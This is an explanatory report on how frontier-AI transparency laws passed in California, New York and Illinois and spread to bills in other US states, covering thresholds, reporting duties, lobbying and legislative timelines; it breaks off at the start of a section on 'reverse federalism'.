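# How Frontier AI Transparency Laws Spread Between US States

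## What a frontier-model transparency law requires, and how California and New York passed theirs

A frontier AI transparency law requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the government. Three US states have such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the second in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law resembles the other two but adds a yearly outside audit, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

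Legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah and elsewhere introduced similar bills, most of which stalled, were narrowed or failed. Such failures are common. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an update from a firm that tracks state legislation, reports well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and just over 100 resulting laws. It is more surprising that three large states, each with its own politics, ended up with nearly the same law.

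### Who the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, and New York later worked from its wording. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This is a general-purpose AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply to large frontier developers.

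Few companies are in it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated five to eight, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (The same article places 10^26 operations far above any existing training run, which is hard to square with a list of companies that the law already covers.)

The computing power threshold is a proxy for capability, since models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable. The revenue threshold is a proxy for a company's means to comply, and the legislature mentioned in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. It has to favor tests that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. The current thresholds, based on a count of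 operations and a revenue figure, come reasonably close to meeting both criteria.

Pairing the two thresholds leaves a gap. A start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on a very capable model before it earns much, and the heavier duties don't apply until its revenue passes $500 million. Brookings also reported a worry that companies might organize themselves to stay just under one of the thresholds. California's legislators partly acknowledged the gap in the act itself, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law.

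"Catastrophic risk" has a precise and rather narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
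- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. The law does not cover discrimination, deepfakes or job losses.

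### What a covered company must do

A large frontier developer's central duty is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release and how it uses outside assessors. The ten also include how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

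The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. As written, a company could set a high danger threshold and weak safeguards, publish both, and comply by keeping to them. But it can no longer publish one policy and follow another, because breaching its own framework violates the law. This is a modest change for companies that had already made such promises. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily committed to test their models and write safety protocols, and the bill's author presented it as a way to turn those commitments into law.

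Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must state basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that already publishes a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a major release, can include all of this there. Developers may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

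A frontier model can be dangerous even if it is never released, and the law partly addresses this risk. A large frontier developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the same office. In California a frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only incident that counts without such harm is a model using deceptive techniques against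 its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Other near misses, such as a theft of weights that the company notices before anyone misuses them, appear to fall outside the reporting duty.

The act's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If covered employees have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the act, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company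 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Finally, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. Without this ban, a developer could satisfy the duty to publish with a framework full of untrue claims.

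Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

### How a state bill moves

A bill's text can change completely between introduction and signature, and the timing of such changes matters to much of this history. A legislator, called the sponsor, introduces the bill in one chamber. The leadership sends it to a committee, which may hold a hearing, amend the bill, or replace its entire text with a substitute while keeping its number. The committee may also do nothing, which is how most bills die. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber holds a floor vote, and the bill then goes through the same steps in the other chamber (except in Nebraska,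 which has only one). If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

California's SB 53 gained its central duties, to publish frameworks and report incidents, only after the Senate had first passed it. Its sponsor introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a bill tracker. An amendment in July added the duties while the bill was in the Assembly, which amended it again on September 5 and passed it on September 12. The Senate therefore voted on these duties only once, on September 13, when it agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

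### California: a veto, a report and a lighter bill

The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply them with computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

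Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He argued that this could create a false sense of security. He remained open to state action, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence.

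On the same day, he recruited experts to supply that evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. The report recommended a policy of "trust, but verify" but endorsed no particular bill. It also found that, since its March draft, evidence had grown that AI models might help novices acquire weapons of mass destruction and that developers might lose control of the models.

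Three weeks later, on July 9, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Until then the bill had contained whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and academic researchers. The amendments added the publication and reporting duties, which Wiener credited to the working group. This was shrewd, because the governor had asked for a law grounded in expert evidence and the amended bill drew on the advice of the governor's own experts. The act's findings cite the group and its report by name.

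Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law still determines what it covers by size, which was his main complaint about SB 1047. More importantly, it replaced the earlier bill's duty to have adequate safeguards, power to switch models off, oversight board and obligations on computing suppliers with duties to disclose.

The bill also became weaker between July and September. Wiener's July version protected contractors as well as employees, but the enacted law protects only certain employees. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The working group had supported outside scrutiny, writing that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", but the law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. According to the San Francisco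 Public Press, Wiener softened the bill after technology lobbyists complained that early drafts contained too many constraints. Anthropic endorsed the final version, and Brookings found that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, though both stressed the need for a single federal rule.

In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

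### New York: a different law, replaced after the vote

By then, New York's legislature had passed its own bill with a different design. Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. In a memo that MultiState summarized, Bores argued that AI laboratories should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The first print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included all four requirements.

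Committee amendments removed two of them, the audit and the whistleblower section. The amended print that the legislature passed in June, under the same title, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither. Bores explained that New York's labor law already covered most if not all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Because the audit was not in the June text, Hochul cannot have removed it, though two later accounts wrongly describe it as part of what New York passed: the law firm DWT's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the NYU Stern Center's article on Illinois.

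The June text was still far stricter than California's. It banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It covered companies based on their spending on computing rather than their revenue. It also applied to knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. This was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way. Its definition of a "safety incident" included events that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, such as a theft of model weights, even if no one had been harmed.

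| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large company | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
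| Yearly third-party audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as the gravest harm | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Highest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, which gave interested groups six months to lobby her. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed the act. So did the American Innovators Network, which had backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year. Dayen, a journalist at *The American Prospect*,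 wrote that the investor Ron Conway, who had fought the bill for months, and the industry association Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for the governor. In December the super PAC Leading the Future, with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress.

It is harder to establish how much any of this influenced Hochul. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quoted an anonymous source whose "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Bores, who was on the other side, had also held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000. Her draft also differed in part from what the industry had requested. A representative of Tech:NYC had told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the act to look more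 like California's law, but Lapowsky's sources said that in negotiations the group had preferred some of the RAISE language, and that Hochul's changes went beyond what it was seeking. The timing is equally consistent with Hochul responding to lobbying and with her wanting a law that another large state had already tested politically.

Hochul's proposal reached the legislators on December 9. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had read it, reported that she had replaced the RAISE Act's text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed the resemblance from the document itself. Hochul at first treated the draft as her best offer, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and the sponsors could not accept it. The two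 sides then reached a deal, and she signed the bill on December 19.

However, Hochul signed the June bill. New York governors often attach a condition to a signature, called a chapter amendment. The governor negotiates changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, then signs the original bill in return for their promise to pass a second bill that alters it. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill", Hochul wrote in her approval memo. The governor's leverage in such a negotiation is the threat of a veto, which Hochul reportedly made. Once she had signed, legislators could in principle have kept the stronger act by not passing the second bill, but they must bargain with the same governor over hundreds of other measures, which is presumably why they keep such promises.

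Lawmakers introduced the second bill on January 6, 2026. Its Senate version, S 8828, passed the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The June act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counted from December 19, that date was March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. The replacement moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

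S 8828, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article. Its definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer match California's almost exactly, and it lists the ten matters that a framework must describe in the same order. The two legislatures also justified their laws in similar words. California's found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by developers was required, and New York's found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary.

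The changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the test based on computing costs, and the rule on distillation. The attorney general can no longer ask a court to stop a violation, only to punish it. Developers no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Lapowsky wrote that Hochul's draft would require companies to report incidents only after harm had occurred. That is nearly right, but as in California, companies must also report a model that deceives its developer, even if no harm has occurred.

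The sponsors won some things back. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, starting when they have reason to believe one has occurred. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must file ownership details with the office and pay for its upkeep. The law also exempts universities engaged in academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

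New York's law adds little in practice for the largest companies, because California's law, SB 53, already bound them. Lapowsky observed that a New York copy would mainly give a second attorney general the power to punish the same conduct. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul welcomed the similarity, calling the result a "unified benchmark" between the two states. Bores instead emphasized New York's additions, which he said proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Those additions are real but small next to what he gave up, which was a ban on releasing certain models. The legislature had voted for that ban in June, and nine months later it had a law that required developers to describe their models instead.

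## Where similar bills were introduced, and what became of them

In early March 2026, while New York's legislature was still considering the rewritten RAISE Act, nine other states had active bills that covered frontier models or other general-purpose AI. *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed bills in Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. The Vermont and Virginia bills are only loosely similar to the frontier transparency laws. Vermont's H 341 mixes rules for general-purpose models with rules for automated decision-making, and the tracker recorded only one kind of duty in Virginia's HB 713 and SB 365.

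The table covers the other seven states, roughly in the order their bills were introduced. Bills with the same or nearly the same text share a row. D and R stand for Democrat and Republican.

| State | Bill and sponsor | Introduced | Earlier text it follows | What it adds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | HB 3506, Daniel Didech (D) | February 18, 2025 | None known; resembles the RAISE Act, which came later | Risk report every 90 days, yearly audit | Passed committee; returned to the Rules Committee on April 11, 2025 |
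| Michigan | HB 4668, Sarah Lightner (R) | Mid-2025 | Original RAISE Act | Third-party audit | Active on March 3, 2026; no law |
| Massachusetts | S 2630, from a bill by Barry Finegold (D) | October 16, 2025 | SB 53 | State AI trust fund | Frontier rules moved into an economic development bill, still pending on August 20, 2026 |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 and SB 2171; the House bill had 15 R sponsors and 1 D | January 22, 2026 | SB 53 | Child safety plans | Passed the House on April 16, 2026; died in the Senate |
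| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Early 2026 | California and New York laws | Child protection plan | Active on March 3, 2026; no law |
| Utah | HB 286, Doug Fiefia (R) | Early 2026 | California and New York laws | Child protection plan | Active on March 3, 2026; no law |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Early 2026 | Resembles part of SB 53 | Rules for generative AI | Narrow frontier provisions became law |
| Illinois | SB 3261 and HB 4705 | Early 2026 | California and New York laws | Child protection plan, third-party audit | Failed |
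| Illinois | SB 3312, Mary Edly-Allen (D), and HB 4799 | February 3, 2026 (SB 3312) | SB 53 | Exemption of incident reports from public-records law | Failed; SB 315 took their place |
| Illinois | SB 3444, Bill Cunningham (D) | February 4, 2026 | No close model | Shield from liability | Failed |
| Illinois | SB 315 | January 24, 2025, on another subject | SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act | Yearly third-party audit | Signed July 6, 2026 |

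*United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules that Tam wrote after September 2026, lists only California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut as states that had acted.

Illinois has five rows, and its failures look worse than they were. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) marks all of the state's frontier bills except SB 315 as failed. But one of those bills, SB 3312, has the same name as SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3312* (2026), shows that the Senate set a new deadline for SB 3312 four times between March 13 and May 15. The Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, and SB 3312 went back to the Assignments Committee the next day.

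SB 315 began in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* (2025). Floor amendments later added its AI text, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) records that the Senate adopted four of them. Edly-Allen's bill therefore formally failed, but most of what it proposed became law through SB 315.

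Unlike the other bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have shielded developers from liability if they published safety protocols and transparency reports. The shield covered critical harms that a developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements, or through an agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444 is therefore not a copy of California's SB 53, which offers no such shield.

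### Two lines of descent

Legislators outside California and New York could draw on the original RAISE Act, which was built around a "safety and security protocol", and SB 53, which was built around a frontier AI framework.

Lightner introduced Michigan's bill in mid-2025, before any governor had signed a frontier AI law, so she had no enacted text to copy. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) judged the bill closer to the original RAISE Act than to California's law. They also noted that it requires an outside auditor to check whether a developer follows its own protocol. This requirement may have come from the first print of the RAISE Act, which still included an audit.

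Michigan's bill may not derive from New York's RAISE Act, because an Illinois bill is older than both. Didech introduced HB 3506 in February 2025, the month before the RAISE Act appeared. Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) would have required a developer to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, and hire a reputable auditor at least once a year. Michigan's drafters could have worked from the Illinois bill, the New York bill or a source common to both. "RAISE line" is a fair name for the group, but it isn't evidence of who copied whom.

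California's influence is much easier to trace. Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, filed a bill on January 17, 2025, long before SB 53 had its central duties. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary, the bill proposed guardrails for frontier models and a trust fund to support AI innovation. A committee then rewrote it. The new version, S 2630 (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, 2025), has a filing date of October 8, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. It kept Finegold's title and a trust fund but took its frontier rules from California. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe it as reproducing the text that California adopted.

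SB 3312 and HB 4799 in Illinois also descend from California's law, and their minor provisions are the best evidence. Two legislatures worried about the same danger might separately decide to require incident reports, but they are much less likely to separately add a public computing cluster to a law on catastrophic risk. California's act provides for CalCompute, and the Illinois bills would have created a consortium to develop ILCompute. The bills would also have required the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates, as California's law does. HB 4799 had the same title as California's act, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to ISACo's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026).

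The two Illinois versions differed on who would receive incident reports. HB 4799 named the attorney general, while SB 3312 named the state's emergency management agency, which is closer to California's choice.

Only the California line of bills has led to comprehensive laws. New York switched to it when Hochul replaced the RAISE Act's text, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call a rapid example of the "Sacramento effect", the pull of California's laws on other states. The original RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models has not taken effect in any state, but Illinois's SB 315 does require a yearly audit, as that act did. The rest of SB 315 borrows from both states. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required disclosure statement and fee resemble New York's additions to the California text.

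### Child protection joined to catastrophic risk

Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah went beyond both models by also covering harm to children (Pluribus News, *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*). The Illinois bill, SB 3261, and the Tennessee bill share a name, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, although Democrats run Illinois and Republicans run Tennessee.

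Tennessee's bill shows how the combination works. It has two sets of duties for two kinds of company, which BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) summarizes:

- A large frontier developer, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a public safety plan that addresses catastrophic risks.
- A large chatbot provider, with at least $25 million in yearly revenue, must publish a child safety plan. The plan addresses foreseeable risks that its chatbot will cause a minor's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

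Both kinds of company must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and report safety incidents to the attorney general. Frontier developers face higher penalties. The frontier provisions use California's terms throughout, including "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", so the bill is best seen as one of those based on California's law, with chatbot rules added.

The chatbot half's revenue threshold is one-twentieth of the other half's, and it can apply to companies that don't train frontier models. Tennessee's legislators limited this half to chatbots with at least a million monthly users. They also excluded certain chatbots, such as those in video games and customer service, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

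One advantage of combining child safety with transparency was legal protection. The Trump administration opposed most state AI laws but had made exceptions for some laws that protect children. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that the bill fell within those exceptions because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build models. He also said the bill would let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal standard for incident reporting if Congress passed one.

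The disadvantage of a combined bill is that it affects more companies and gives opponents more to attack. The trade group NetChoice (2026) testified that Tennessee's bill imposed vague and costly mandates, raised free-speech problems and fell hardest on start-ups and small businesses. The last objection is weak against the frontier provisions, which have a $500 million threshold. It is somewhat stronger against the chatbot provisions, though a company with $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users is not a small business.

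None of the four combined bills became law. Illinois comes closest to a fair test of whether combining hurts a bill's chances, because its legislature had a combined bill and a plain one in the same session and passed the plain one. That is only one case, and the combined bill may have failed for unrelated reasons. Tennessee's combined bill, however, won every recorded vote in a Republican House, which suggests that combining doesn't always hurt.

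### How Tennessee's bill died

The Tennessee House passed HB 1898 by 94–0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). A House subcommittee had approved it 7–0 on March 18, followed by the Commerce Committee 20–0 on March 25 and the Government Operations Committee 11–0 on March 30.

In Tennessee, matching bills usually move through the two chambers in parallel. On April 15, the day before the House vote, the Senate version, SB 2171, reached the floor, and the Senate sent it back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. Doris said the text before the Senate incorporated feedback from the White House, so sponsors had already narrowed the bill when the Senate returned it to committee.

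The House bill arrived in the Senate on April 20 and passed "first consideration", an introductory step that involves no decision on a bill's merits. LegiScan lists no later action. The legislature adjourned for good on April 23, according to Baker Donelson's *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), and BillTrack50 lists SB 2171 as dead from April 24. The full Senate never held a final vote on either version. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year legislature, supporters would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

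It isn't clear why the Senate hesitated. Possible reasons include White House pressure, which legislators in Utah and Nebraska also faced, and opposition from groups such as NetChoice. The bill returned to committee eight days before adjournment, where it could die without anyone having to vote against it.

### Massachusetts: a frontier law inside a spending bill

Among states without such a law, Massachusetts came closest to passing one. Senators put a Transparency in Frontier AI Act into a large economic development bill instead of passing S 2630 on its own. Representative Cusack of Braintree proposed adding an act of the same name to the House's bill, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*.

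The Senate passed its version on July 23, 2026. The package includes $575.4 million in borrowing, according to the chamber's announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). It would also allow two-family homes on residential lots across the state and set safety rules for fast electric bikes. The frontier AI rules had changed within a week. The earlier draft, as described in EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, included a commission to consider whether to require audits, while the version that passed required them.

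Including a frontier bill in a large package wins it support from people who care mainly about housing or research grants, and legislators are reluctant to let such a package fail. But a dispute over zoning can then hold up the AI rules. The House had passed its own version on July 8, so a conference committee, a small group of members from both chambers, had to negotiate a single text.

In earlier sessions, Massachusetts legislators would have had to finish this work by the end of July. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reported that new rules let them hold formal sessions on conference bills after that date. The proposal was still pending on August 20, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), which described it as an attempt at the strictest state safeguards in the country. Tam's later list of states that had acted does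 not include Massachusetts.

### Connecticut's partial copy

IAPP's tracker classed Connecticut's SB 5 as covering both frontier models and generative AI. Tam describes the state's frontier rules as narrower than those of California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut's rules focus on internal ways to report risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

Both have counterparts in SB 53. The other three laws also require developers to inform the public and the state. A concern raised through an internal channel reaches the state only if an employee takes it outside the company or the company chooses to pass it on. Connecticut therefore counts as a partial copy rather than a fourth state with the same law.

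There is a reasonable case for this choice. People in Connecticut can already read the frameworks that developers publish online under California's law, but workers' protection against dismissal usually depends on the employment law of the state where they work. A state that wanted to add something useful to California's law with little effort might therefore begin with whistleblowers. The benefit in Connecticut is probably small for now, since the largest AI developers employ most of their technical staff elsewhere.

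### Party control and the legislative calendar

Including California and New York, legislators in nine states introduced bills closely related to the two laws. Grouped by the party that controls the governorship and the legislature, the outcomes divide sharply:

| Control | States with a bill | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York | Three comprehensive laws, one partial law, one bill last reported pending |
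| Republican | Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah | No laws |
| Divided | Michigan | No law |

(Nebraska's single chamber is officially nonpartisan, but most of its members are Republicans.)

Republicans have both sponsored these bills and voted for them. They sponsored the bills in Michigan and Utah and supplied 15 of the 16 sponsors of HB 1898. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate by 52–5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). When members of either party have voted on a frontier bill on the floor, most have supported it, but not every bill has made it through both chambers and past the governor.

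Session length may explain part of this, because the Republican states in the group also have short sessions. Utah's constitution limits the yearly session to 45 days, and Nebraska's legislature normally meets for 60 working days in even-numbered years. California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts give legislators many more months to negotiate. SB 53's late rewriting would have been impossible on Utah's schedule. Michigan complicates the explanation, since its legislature sits for most of the year and its bill still did not become law. Connecticut passed a partial law despite its short session in even years. Nine states are too few to separate the effect of party from that of session length.

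An ice storm disrupted the start of Tennessee's 2026 session and shortened the period for filing bills. The House then paused its other standing committees so that members could concentrate on the budget, and the session ended with an unprecedented number of conference committees, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *2026 Legislative Recap* (2026). HB 1898, a bill on a technical subject that few voters had asked about, spent more than a month in a subcommittee before its first vote and competed with all other business for time in the session's last few days.

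Deadlines can also end a bill in states with longer sessions. HB 3506 cleared an Illinois House committee 7–4, but House leaders never called it for a floor vote, according to the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill over compliance problems and trade secrets. When the deadline passed in April 2025, the bill returned to the Rules Committee under House rules. The four votes against it in committee suggest real disagreement, unlike in Tennessee.

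Frontier bills have not failed unusually often. If matching bills count once and SB 3444 is left out, the nine states produced about a dozen bills, of which three became comprehensive laws, or roughly one in four. About one in ten of all AI-related bills in 2025 became law, according to MultiState's figures. The comparison is rough because the samples differ in size and period.

### Chatbot laws spread further

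Frontier bills are a small share of state AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. Estimates for 2026 put the number of new bills at 240 or more by February 1. IAPP's tracker leaves out bills about a single sector, such as health care or hiring, yet only 13 of its 55 active entries on March 3 had provisions specific to frontier or other general-purpose models.

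Chatbots drew far more interest from state legislators than frontier AI did. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 bills centered on chatbots in 30 states, over three times as many states as had closely related frontier bills. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah had already passed chatbot laws in 2025. By September 2026, state legislatures had passed more than two dozen bills that year on child safety in social media and AI, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). That total includes social media laws, so the number about chatbots is lower.

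The newer chatbot laws are also stricter in some respects than the frontier laws. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, while SB 53 requires no independent audit of the most powerful models. A New York law that Hochul signed that autumn bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior toward children, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The attorney general can seek to have a chatbot shut down under that law, but can seek only penalties under the rewritten RAISE Act.

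The most obvious reason for the difference is that chatbots are already harming children, and parents can describe that harm to a committee, whereas a model helping to kill more than 50 people is still only a prediction. Each legislature also has a reason to want its own chatbot law, because the law can give the state's attorney general a way to act for the state's children. A published safety framework, by contrast, benefits every state once one state requires it.

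Tennessee considered a chatbot bill and a frontier AI bill in the same session. The chatbot bill, *SB 1700* (2026), would require companies to publish safety test results and give users a way to report harmful incidents, duties much like those in the frontier bill. LegiPlex (2026), a bill tracker, lists the chatbot bill as passed on May 22, a month after the frontier bill died in a Senate committee.

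## The case for every state passing the same law

A state that copies California's law gains little for its own residents, who can already read the frameworks that developers publish under California's. But supporters of copying argue that once enough large states have the same law, the country has a national standard in practice, which Congress can then write into federal law.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist, calls this "reverse federalism". He explained it in a May 2026 interview, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, and at more length that July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). His argument has four steps:

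1. Congress is deadlocked, so the states will regulate frontier AI first.
2. A few large states cover so much of the market that developers will follow their rules everywhere.
3. If those states' texts match, complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one.
4. Congress will find it easier to adopt a text that several states have passed than to write a new one.

### How well the steps hold

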